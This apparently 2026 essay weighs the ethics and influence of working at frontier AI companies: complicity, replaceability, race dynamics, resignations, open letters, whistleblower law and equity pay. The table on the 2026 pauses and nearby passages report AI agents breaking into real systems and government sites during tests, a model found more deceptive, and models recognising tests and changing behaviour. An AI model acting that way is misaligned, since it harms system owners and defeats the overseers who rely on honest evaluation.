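Responsibility depends on whether the person acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing, and knew the principal act was wrong. Badness is how wrong that act was. Contribution depends on how much she helped, how close her help was to the final harm, and whether she could undo it, among other things. Shared purpose is how far she wanted what the wrongdoers wanted.

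A bank teller who opens the safe at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but has no choice, so his responsibility is zero and, under the formula, so is his blame. An AI researcher with other job offers can't use this defence. She probably can't plead ignorance either if she takes a safety job because she believes the company's models are dangerous.

Suppose, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the company's wrong has a badness of 0.8. A safety researcher bears full responsibility for her choices, contributes 0.05 to the wrong and does not share its purpose. Her blame is

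1 × 0.8 × 0.05 + 1 × 0 = 0.04.

If a manager contributes 0.1 and is half committed to releasing the model whatever the danger, the formula gives 0.08 + 0.5 = 0.58. Most of the difference comes from what the manager wants. This fits the common view that purpose matters, but the formula adds the same amount for a shared purpose whether the wrong is petty or catastrophic. It is therefore more useful as a list of questions than as a measurement.

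In this framework, being easy to replace reduces a person's blame but does not remove it. A contribution is essential if the harm could not easily have happened without it. Reagle's example is someone who smuggles a rifle past security for an assassin. An employee whom the company could easily replace still contributes to the harm, but her contribution is not essential. Reagle also mentions a researcher who develops a better method of facial recognition. She contributes to harm that others later do with it, though she does not join in that harm and may not deserve any blame.

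Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher, gives the excuse of making no difference even less weight. He points out that accomplices are puzzling because people hold them responsible even though the wrong would often have occurred without them. His solution is that people are accountable for wrongs they intentionally take part in, "independently of the actual difference I make". Herlinde Pauer-Studer explains and criticises this solution in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*.

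Kutz describes an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. The engineer may dislike what the company does, but he takes part in it by continually working with the company. Kutz also describes Miriam, a pacifist who develops technology in a university laboratory funded by the Defense Department. The military will probably use the technology in weapons, but Miriam says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

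"I only work on safety" is a better excuse than Miriam's, because safety work can make sense without the aim of building more powerful AI. A researcher who tests a model for dangerous abilities may hope the results persuade the company not to release it. But some safety jobs make sense only as part of the company's plans. If a team's task is to make a model acceptable to customers by a launch date, its members can hardly say they take no part in the launch.

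Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on what people can believe about themselves. Some people are good at self-deception and could mentally separate their job from its consequences for years. She would ask whether a person's description of their role fits the organisation's rules and aims, whatever that person feels about it. Her example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the Nazi SS, whose role depended on the principles of the organisation he served.

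The test is useful for a safety researcher, though an AI company is nothing like the SS. If the company's rules let her report a danger and require managers to respond, she can accurately describe her job as reducing the danger. If the company always asks for her assessment after it has decided to release a model, her real job is to justify the release, even if she believes otherwise.

A complicit person may still have made the right choice. Chiara Lepora once gave medical advice in a poor country at war, and a young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when he raped people. She said yes. Her answer may have protected victims from disease, but she worried that it made her complicit. In his review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, Hugo Slim explains that Lepora and Goodin regard complicity as a matter of degree. Sometimes a complicit act is the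 best one available in a bad situation.

Slim adds that some readers may find this view too permissive, because it lets good results justify involvement with almost anyone. But Lepora and Goodin insist that the lesser evil is still an evil, and that pure intentions do not cancel it. They also want people to recognise early that they have "a case to answer". A researcher who follows this advice would work out her justification before she joins an AI company, when she can still easily turn down the job.

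### Working for a company that does more harm than good

Carlsmith thinks that an employee should by default expect to strengthen whatever the institution is doing, so if the institution makes the world worse, a typical employee does too. If someone who believes that an AI company is harmful overall does its accounts well or recruits good engineers for it, she helps it do more of everything, including the things she dislikes.

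Carlsmith thinks a person's own work can outweigh this. He believes that people he knows who worry about AI safety do good at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful overall. But he wants anyone who makes this argument to examine the particular case and allow for bias, because it is convenient to believe one is the exception.

Replaceability changes how much the default effect matters. Suppose that every employee adds 1 unit of harm by making the company stronger. In the earlier example, the researcher's 3 units of good at the company fall to 2, and the runner-up's 1 unit falls to 0. If he would otherwise do nothing useful, the total is 2 if she joins and 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 if she declines. Declining is better by 0.5 units, as before, because the company gets the same general help whichever of them it hires.

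However, if the company would otherwise leave the job empty, the extra harm makes declining better by 2.5 to 2, whereas joining was better by 3 to 2.5 without it. When talent is scarce, a researcher's safety work is more valuable, but she is also responsible for more of the general help she gives her employer.

Carlsmith thinks that even if she would do more good than harm, it is a further question whether it is permissible for her to work there. Moral rules against taking part in certain wrongs may forbid a job that has good effects overall. A consequentialist might also ask what policy she would want everyone in her position to follow.

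This question matters when many people reason the same way. Suppose 100 researchers who worry about AI are considering jobs at a company. Each thinks her choice hardly matters because another of the 100 will take the job if she refuses. If they all refuse, the company must hire people who worry less or leave the jobs empty. That might make its models more dangerous, or it might force the company to slow down. Whether or not a policy of refusing is right, its effects are much larger than any of the 100 would expect from considering only her own choice.

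Carlsmith relies on a reasonably strong intuition that some people he knows are right to work on safety at AI companies, but he does not settle whether such work is permissible. If his intuition is reliable, a company's net harm is not enough on its own to show that nobody should work there. But bias can easily affect intuitions about friends and colleagues, and Carlsmith gives people who don't share his intuition little reason to change their minds.

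One critic told Carlsmith that his post read like a full justification for not joining Anthropic. The critic thought Carlsmith had overlooked working against the companies, for example as a diplomat or lobbyist for an international treaty. Another reader replied that Carlsmith had weighed the objections differently. Carlsmith did discuss efforts to restrain AI development, but he chose not to publish his comparison of Anthropic with his other options. His argument therefore gives clearer support to the claim that such a job can be right than to the claim that it was his best choice.

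### When companies say that others will build it anyway

AI companies also use the replaceability argument when they say that a less careful rival would build the same technology if they stopped. Carlsmith takes this defence seriously but adds that it can also be a bad excuse. People might say that others will build the technology anyway when they mainly want to be involved themselves.

A numerical example shows why critics call the race a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies can each hold back or race, and a higher number means a better result for that company.

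| | Company B holds back | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and so does B. Both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

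If winning the race alone were worth only 2, perhaps because the winner might lose control of its own system, each company would prefer to hold back as long as the other did. They would then need only enough trust in each other, or a reliable way to check on each other.

Some decision theorists think that rational players can cooperate even in a true prisoner's dilemma if they reason alike. When A and B are sure to make the same choice, they get 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if neither does, so both should hold back. On this view, a company should follow the policy it wants every company to follow, and "others will build it anyway" doesn't justify building it.

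Carlsmith, like Karnofsky, replies that some rivals seem ready to go ahead whatever anyone else does. Their choices do not depend on the same reasoning as Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't influence them by adopting a better policy. He mentions theories under which Anthropic should act as these rivals would if they had wiser views, but finds this less natural. He concludes that the dilemma does not show that Anthropic should shut down on its own.

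Having a determined rival removes one argument for holding back, but it doesn't show that racing makes the world safer. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if only reckless companies race. A careful company that joins and wins might reduce it to 15%, but if it mainly makes the others hurry, the chance might rise to 25%. The careful company should race only in the first case, even though it has a determined rival in both. The size of the lead also matters. A company that is two years ahead could hold back for much of that time and still be ahead.

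Ellen complained that the staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic can all use this argument while competing with one another. He was responding to 80,000 Hours' suggestion that faster work by existing companies might keep less cautious projects out of the field. He asked whether OpenAI's speed with ChatGPT had stopped Google from starting new AI projects.

The three companies can't all be the most careful, but each could truthfully claim to be more careful than some other developer. That claim justifies much less, because even the second least careful company could make it, and if that company withdrew, those left in the race might be safer on average. The argument needs evidence about who would gain the departing company's customers, staff and investment.

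A determined rival may also believe it has no choice. If company A races because it expects B to race, and B races because it expects the same of A, each will seem impossible to persuade to the other. Rivals' public statements are therefore limited evidence of what they would do under an agreement they trusted. In autumn 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for limits on AI development, which suggests that at least some leading competitors might accept such an agreement.

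Replaceability also applies to the people who run the companies. One of Carlsmith's readers asked whether investors would fire Amodei if he tried to pull Anthropic out of the race. Another replied that, as of November 2024, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, controlled three of the five board seats. Investors could not fire him on their own, but the second reader thought a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust and then replace the board. A chief executive who says his company must stay in the race may therefore be describing pressure from inside the company as well as from competitors.

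Governments can change the choice companies face. In the example above, suppose a law lowers the payoff from racing by 2. Racing while the other company holds back then pays 2 instead of 4, and racing when both race pays −1 instead of 1. Each company now does better by holding back, whatever the other does. The law has to reach the determined rivals too, including those in other countries, or the careful companies will still have their excuse for racing.

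A company that builds dangerous AI only because its rivals would do so should welcome such a law. Supporting regulation is some evidence that this is a company's real reason, but it is weak evidence if the company's proposal leaves open who would enforce the rules, as the one from OpenAI's leaders did.

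## What employees have achieved by objecting, leaving and speaking out

Some people see the chance to object to what an AI company does, or to leave and say why, as one reason to work there. 80,000 Hours thinks that safety-minded employees can become part of a company's "conscience", especially at a smaller one. But it expects internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations to often make no difference and sometimes backfire, so it advises readers not to take a job mainly for this kind of influence.

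### Voice and exit

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called objecting from within an organisation "voice" and leaving it "exit". One of his examples was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, switched to lorries. Their departure did not worry the managers either, because the state covered the railways' losses. Something similar could happen at an AI company if its most worried researchers leave and investors keep funding it.

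Voice carries more weight if the people who object might leave and the company would suffer. Leaving aside publicity and conscience, managers have a reason to give in when

chance that staff leave × cost of losing them > cost of what they ask for.

Suppose 20 researchers ask for a safeguard that would cost $30 million, and losing them would cost the company $100 million. If managers see a 50% chance that the researchers will leave if refused, the expected loss from refusing is $50 million, so they should agree. At a 20% chance, the expected loss is only $20 million, so they should refuse. The request also has to reach someone with the power to grant it. A team leader may agree with the request but have no money or chips to offer.

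### Departures from OpenAI and the board crisis

Around the end of 2020, a group of researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic rather than stay and argue for change. Dario Amodei, one of them, has since said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. Their departure did not visibly slow OpenAI, which released ChatGPT two years later, but it created a competitor that OpenAI had to take into account. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies within a year.

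If so, Anthropic's founders changed OpenAI more after leaving than they had while working there. But they also created another company competing to build AI, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause that had made its policy distinctive. Whether their exit reduced the danger depends on whether the example they set did more good than speeding up AI development did harm, and nobody has measured either effect.

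Employees made their most effective threat to leave in November 2023, in support of a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

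The threat was believable because the staff had new jobs waiting, and losing nearly all of them would have destroyed the company. So the staff of a frontier AI company can overrule its board. But OpenAI had given its board the power to put the mission above profit, and the staff used their leverage against that board. According to OpenAI's summary of a law firm's later review, the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, so the episode is poor evidence of which side employees would take in a dispute about safety. It does show that a few worried researchers can't count on this kind of leverage unless most of their colleagues agree with them.

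In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to its superalignment team, which worked on aligning superintelligence, but it repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI's chief scientist), resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

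Later that month OpenAI's board formed a safety committee that included Altman. The timing suggests that the resignations contributed to the decision, although OpenAI was also starting to train its next major model. The committee was not what the team had asked for. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival company, and continued his research there.

### The exit agreements and the right to warn

A contract dispute that same month had a much clearer result. OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in 2024, refused to sign. He put at risk nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI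 stopped using them and told former employees that they could keep their shares.

Former staff caused this change, with the help of the press. It helped that reporters could read the contracts, that people could see what was wrong with them without technical knowledge, and that OpenAI could give way without delaying a product. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the law had little to do with it. Kokotajlo had already left and couldn't withhold his work, so his leverage came from the embarrassment he could cause.

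In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risk, to support open criticism, and to let staff report dangers anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

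California later turned part of this into law with SB 53, which requires the largest developers to let some of their staff report concerns anonymously within the company. It does not require them to provide a channel to an independent body. The signatories had described the problem that SB 53 addresses, but many other people campaigned for the law, so it is hard to say how much the signatories contributed.

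### Two resignations from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until he resigned in February 2026. His listed achievements there included deploying defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and writing one of the first AI safety cases. In his parting letter, quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened*, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said he hoped to study poetry. He did not name a decision he thought was wrong or ask Anthropic to do anything.

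Sharma's record is good evidence that safety work inside companies is valuable, since the defences he worked on went into real products. His resignation had no effect as a protest that outsiders can detect. Later the same month, Anthropic's new scaling policy took effect without the pledge to pause. Nobody could use his letter to argue against that change, because he had not said which pressures he meant.

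Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned in September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked on capabilities, specifically pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

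Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would behave responsibly and so they had to get there first. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) stresses that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. He considered it inadequate given the pressure of the race, and thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

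He urged other researchers to demand different conditions. He believed that the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies on the pace of development more workable, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* (in Turkish) quotes his posts at length.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already called for regulation, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

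Coxon prompted a frank admission from a senior colleague and gave a politician an occasion to act. There is less evidence that he changed what Anthropic does. Amodei published his argument for slower progress later that month, but he had already signed an open letter on the subject in July. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon himself accepted that his exit would not slow the race.

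Coxon had also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He feared that it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew. His refusal to exaggerate makes him a more credible witness, but he gave Anthropic no particular fault to correct.

### Open letters signed by employees of rival companies

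In early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, in support of their competitor Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on military use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The letter failed to protect Anthropic. The US government designated the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI got the contract. The letter is still evidence that staff can organise across companies on a simple moral issue.

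The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had more signatories, and they were more senior. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies eventually signed it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They feared that once AI systems do most AI research, progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or control, and pointed out that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

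The signatories asked only for the means to slow down later, although news reports described their request as a call for a slowdown. This narrower request let people with quite different views sign. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the tools would not become excessive.

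The signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta AI's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Andrew Trask, cited in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compared the signatures with each company's employee count on LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are rough, and they count people in sales and other jobs far from research. Even so, most employees had not signed, and nobody threatened to leave.

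OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter at once. OpenAI wrote that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond (Gold 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The endorsements required little of the companies, because the signatories had directed their request to the government and asked for nothing that would delay a product. Anthropic's chief executive had also signed the letter, so the company's endorsement was hardly a concession to its staff.

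The letter may have mattered more for what the companies learned about each other. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed it because it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. A company that would hold back if its rivals did needs to know that they are willing, and after July each company could see that its rivals' research chiefs had signed. The government has moved more slowly. The accord that President Trump and six companies signed in September covers internal controls and audits, but not the tools the employees had requested.

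### Who caused the pauses of 2026

Several companies stopped or delayed work in 2026. The order of events suggests that employees who had spoken out had less influence on those decisions than it might seem.

| Decision | What happened beforehand | Part played by staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some evaluations (summer) | Their models had broken into real computer systems during tests | Staff investigated and added monitoring |
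| OpenAI holds back its largest reinforcement learning run (August) | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability | Its research chiefs had signed the July letter |
| OpenAI abandons the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor | Staff did the testing |
| OpenAI halts training of its latest models (September) | Its agents had probed US government sites | No known protest over these incidents |
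| Anthropic postpones training its next model from November to January | Amodei cited security and alignment, and denied that an incident was the cause | Hubinger had said publicly that the company lacked a plan |

OpenAI's decisions all followed an incident or a bad test result. Altman made this connection himself in a podcast interview on the day the July letter appeared. He said that the models' breakout from their test environment had raised long-term questions, and that companies might have to pace development so that society could prepare. He held this view before he could have seen the letter's effects.

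The effect of outside pressure is hard to separate from that of the incidents, because the break-ins led to both the pauses and the public alarm. Florida's attorney general went to court only in September, after OpenAI had held back its largest run. But a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers can expect lawsuits and investigations before anyone announces them.

Employees made a difference mainly through their ordinary work. They build the monitoring systems that catch misbehaving agents, run the tests that find a model deceptive, and report the results to managers. OpenAI's new procedure gives senior reviewers a veto over training runs, so an employee in that role can now stop a run directly by objecting. This evidence supports joining a company to build and run such checks more than it supports the idea that employees can force a pause by protesting when nothing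 has gone wrong.

Anthropic's delay is the most likely exception. Nearly a tenth of the company had signed a letter about pacing and, if Amodei is right, no incident explains the delay. But Amodei also wanted slower progress, and nobody has shown that he would have decided differently if his employees had said nothing. The wish to secure the model's weights could be enough to explain the delay.

### Joining a company in order to raise the alarm

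Some people think a worried person should take a job at an AI company to be able to warn the world if she sees something terrible. Joe Rogero is sympathetic to having someone in that position, but he doubts a newcomer would be much use. Companies reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, and he expects them to restrict it further as the stakes rise. Some senior staff say privately that they would blow the whistle, and a new employee is unlikely to see more than they do.

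Rogero also thinks a whistleblower gets only one chance. Even if the law stops a company from firing her, managers can keep her away from sensitive research afterwards. She may therefore wait for better evidence until it is too late. The evidence also has to be clear to outsiders. He doesn't expect the danger to become obvious at any single moment, so evidence that looks like proof to a researcher may mean little to a politician.

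The cases only partly support Rogero's worry about access. Kokotajlo did not need a senior post to see the exit agreement, because OpenAI showed it to departing employees. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and he needed no secret documents to make his claims about what colleagues believed. But neither man revealed a hidden danger in a model, which would require the access Rogero has in mind. The problem may be getting worse, because Anthropic's restricted computing clusters, which should make theft harder, also reduce the number of employees who could notice that something is wrong.

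People can speak out publicly more than once. Kokotajlo followed his refusal to sign with the *Right to Warn* letter, and Leike criticised OpenAI in 2024 and then signed the 2026 letter as an Anthropic employee. Hubinger kept his job after agreeing with Coxon. But Kokotajlo and Leike lost access to OpenAI's internal information when they left, so their knowledge of its newest models soon went out of date. Rogero's point holds for someone who wants to report something confidential and keep working at the company.

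Employees also have reason to fear for their jobs. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is itself a warning to everyone still at the company. The three researchers who said in October that OpenAI had fired them give staff another reason to be careful.

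Rogero's demand for clear evidence fits the record best. Suppose a regulator sees a 10% chance that a company is hiding a serious danger. An employee then resigns and calls the company reckless. If employees are twice as likely to do this when the danger is real as when it is not, the regulator's estimate should rise to

2 / (2 + 9) ≈ 18%.

If she instead hands over a test report that is 20 times as likely to exist when the danger is real, the estimate should rise to

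20 / (20 + 9) ≈ 69%.

OpenAI's exit agreements were the stronger kind of evidence, and the company withdrew them quickly. Sharma gave readers almost nothing to check. Coxon's testimony was sincere, but many experts had already said the same things, and he was careful to say that he had no example of a broken rule. The break-in at Hugging Face was convincing without a whistleblower because the victim was another company.

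Someone who still wants to be able to raise the alarm would therefore do best in a job that produces evidence, such as testing models or investigating incidents. She should also decide in advance what finding would lead her to speak out.

### What the law protects

California gives AI employees the most specific protection now in force. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law does not mention journalists or social media, so it would not have covered a post like Coxon's.

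If an employee sues for retaliation, the law requires her to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway. This helps employees whose employers give another reason for dismissing them.

The largest developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation, and show the reports to their directors and officers at least once a quarter, except any who are under suspicion.

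LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds large gaps in the law. It protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That could include everyone who works on information security or only a small part of the safety team, and courts may have to decide. The law doesn't protect outside evaluators or contractors, though companies often hire contractors to attack models in tests. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A company that retaliates faces a state fine of at most $10,000, although the employee can also sue for damages.

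The law also sets a high threshold for a catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The damage from the Hugging Face break-in was probably too small to meet it, so an employee who had predicted the break-in and told the attorney general would have needed to show a violation of the law, such as a failure to follow the company's own safety framework.

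| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Violations of the law, including SB 53 | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for serious safety risks | Catastrophic risks, even if the company has broken no law | In force |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees and contractors | Violations, and dangers to public health or safety | In force |
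| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and some relatives | Breaches of the AI Act | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Current and former employees, and contractors | AI security failures, violations, and substantial dangers to the public | Proposed |

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI whistleblower bill in May 2025. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal because it has no threshold of 50 victims and would not require an employee to identify a broken law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons put similar protections into an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Grassley tried to fast-track the original bill in late September, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does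 not pass before the new Congress meets in January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which it has shared with members of Congress, would require developers to protect whistleblowers, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. AI legislation has support in both parties, but divided government makes its timing uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

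Protecting employees from punishment also achieves little if nobody acts on what they report. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the state's emergency office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. Congress could be more receptive from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming Democratic committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies. They will be able to summon witnesses and demand documents, so they would not have to rely on an employee's word alone.

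### If AI can do the researchers' work

Employees' leverage depends partly on how hard they are to replace, and AI companies expect to automate much of AI research. A pessimistic argument from early 2026 is that automation will make threats to leave ineffective, and that safety researchers may be scarce for only another 12 to 18 months. In the earlier example, losing 20 researchers would cost a company $100 million, so a 50% chance of losing them justified a $30 million safeguard. If AI systems can do half of the researchers' work, losing them would cost $50 million. The expected loss would then be $25 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the company should refuse to pay for it.

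The same argument implies that selling shares to the public will further reduce employees' influence, because a company will then answer to investors who want growth. Its leaders may come to worry more about a fall in the share price than about a walkout by researchers.

One reader objected that safety researchers never had any leverage, because companies pay for safety research to keep their best capabilities researchers happy, and nothing will change until AI can replace those people too. The resignations at OpenAI in May 2024 fit this account, since the safety team did not get its chips. The account fits 2026 less well, because after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had its own reasons to want people who could keep its agents under control.

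Automation can also make the remaining staff more valuable. If one researcher directs 50 AI agents, the company loses the work of all 50 when she leaves, unless somebody else can take over. Safety work may be especially slow to automate fully, because models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. A company that wants to know whether its AI systems are deceiving it can't safely leave all the checking to similar systems. How long safety staff remain hard to replace depends on whether companies wait for trustworthy AI before handing over the checking, and a company in a hurry might not wait.

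Employees also have leverage that does not depend on their labour. Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI when the company gave way, and no AI system could have replaced him as a witness to how it treated its staff. A stock market listing could help such witnesses, because American securities law protects employees of listed companies who report that their employer has misled investors, and the regulator can pay them a reward. Staff could report, for example, that their company had told shareholders its safeguards worked when its own tests showed that they did not.

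## How pay, secrecy and colleagues affect judgement

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made many of its employees rich, including people whose job is to say when a model is too dangerous to release. Some critics think a job like this changes the person who takes it, because her pay depends on the company's success, she can't freely discuss what she knows, and most of the people she talks to every day believe in the company. Even if her judgement stays the same, the public may take her presence as a sign that the company is safe.

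### Shares that lose value if the company slows down

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or options to buy shares at a fixed price. Equity usually vests, or becomes the employee's to keep, after a set time. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Jacob Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic. He had worked there for four months and needed six for it to vest, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Employees who stay longer keep their vested shares when they leave, but a long pause in AI development could make those shares worth much less, so they have a financial reason to oppose a pause even after they resign.

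Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026) reports that people with Anthropic stock options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September. Divided equally among the company's 5,300 employees, those gains would be about $22 million each, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost each employee more than $2 million.

The real distribution is uneven, and former staff hold some of the options. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimates that about 5,100 Anthropic employees hold more than $1 million each, according to 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026). Sacra, a research firm, put the number at roughly 2,800 current and former employees, but it counted only vested equity and assumed a slightly lower share price. Both firms used models because Anthropic doesn't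 disclose what each person owns.

Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, says few people left Anthropic, because they knew what leaving would cost them. But people also stay in jobs because they like the work, and staying for the money doesn't prove that someone has misjudged a risk. Motives in the 2023 revolt at OpenAI are also unclear. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* points out that the staff who pressed for Sam Altman's return held valuable equity, but they may also have been loyal to him.

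Research on other professions gives better evidence about judgement. In a 2001 survey of trainee doctors, 61% said that drug companies' promotions did not affect what they prescribed, but only 16% thought this was true of other doctors. A 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that studies sponsored by drug and device makers were about a third more likely than others to reach favourable conclusions. The way sponsors design their studies could partly explain this, so it doesn't show that money changed how individual researchers read their results.

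An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat gives more relevant evidence. Factories there chose and paid the firms that checked their pollution. For a random selection of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit.

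The experiment is strong evidence that auditors become more honest when they don't depend on the company they check, although it changed several things at once. Nobody has run anything similar at an AI company. The effect there could be larger, because evidence about AI risk is more ambiguous than a pollution reading and leaves more room for wishful thinking. But employees who own shares also have a reason to prevent accidents that would embarrass the company. The conflict of interest is worst when a danger is uncertain or far off and a delay would cost money now.

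### The proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash

In *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity* (2024), Adam Scholl, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, complained that nearly everyone responsible for warning of danger at an AI company risks losing huge sums by doing so. He proposed paying these people entirely in cash, so that they would no longer lose money on their shares when the company stopped a release.

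His readers' main objection was that a warning is more convincing if the person giving it stands to lose by it. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, and that evaluators with shares warn less often than those without, both when a model is dangerous and when it is safe.

| | Evaluator paid in cash | Evaluator paid in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning if the model is dangerous | 80% | 40% |
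| Chance of a warning if the model is safe | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that the model is dangerous after a warning | 31% | 47% |
| Chance that the model is dangerous after no warning | 2.7% | 6.6% |

The evaluator with shares is more believable when she warns, but she misses 60% of the dangerous models, compared with 20% for an evaluator paid in cash. Paying her in shares makes sense only if managers would ignore most warnings from someone paid in cash. Outsiders may not find her more believable, because many people think AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Owning shares helps her credibility more inside the company, where she can tell colleagues that a delay will hurt her shares as much as theirs.

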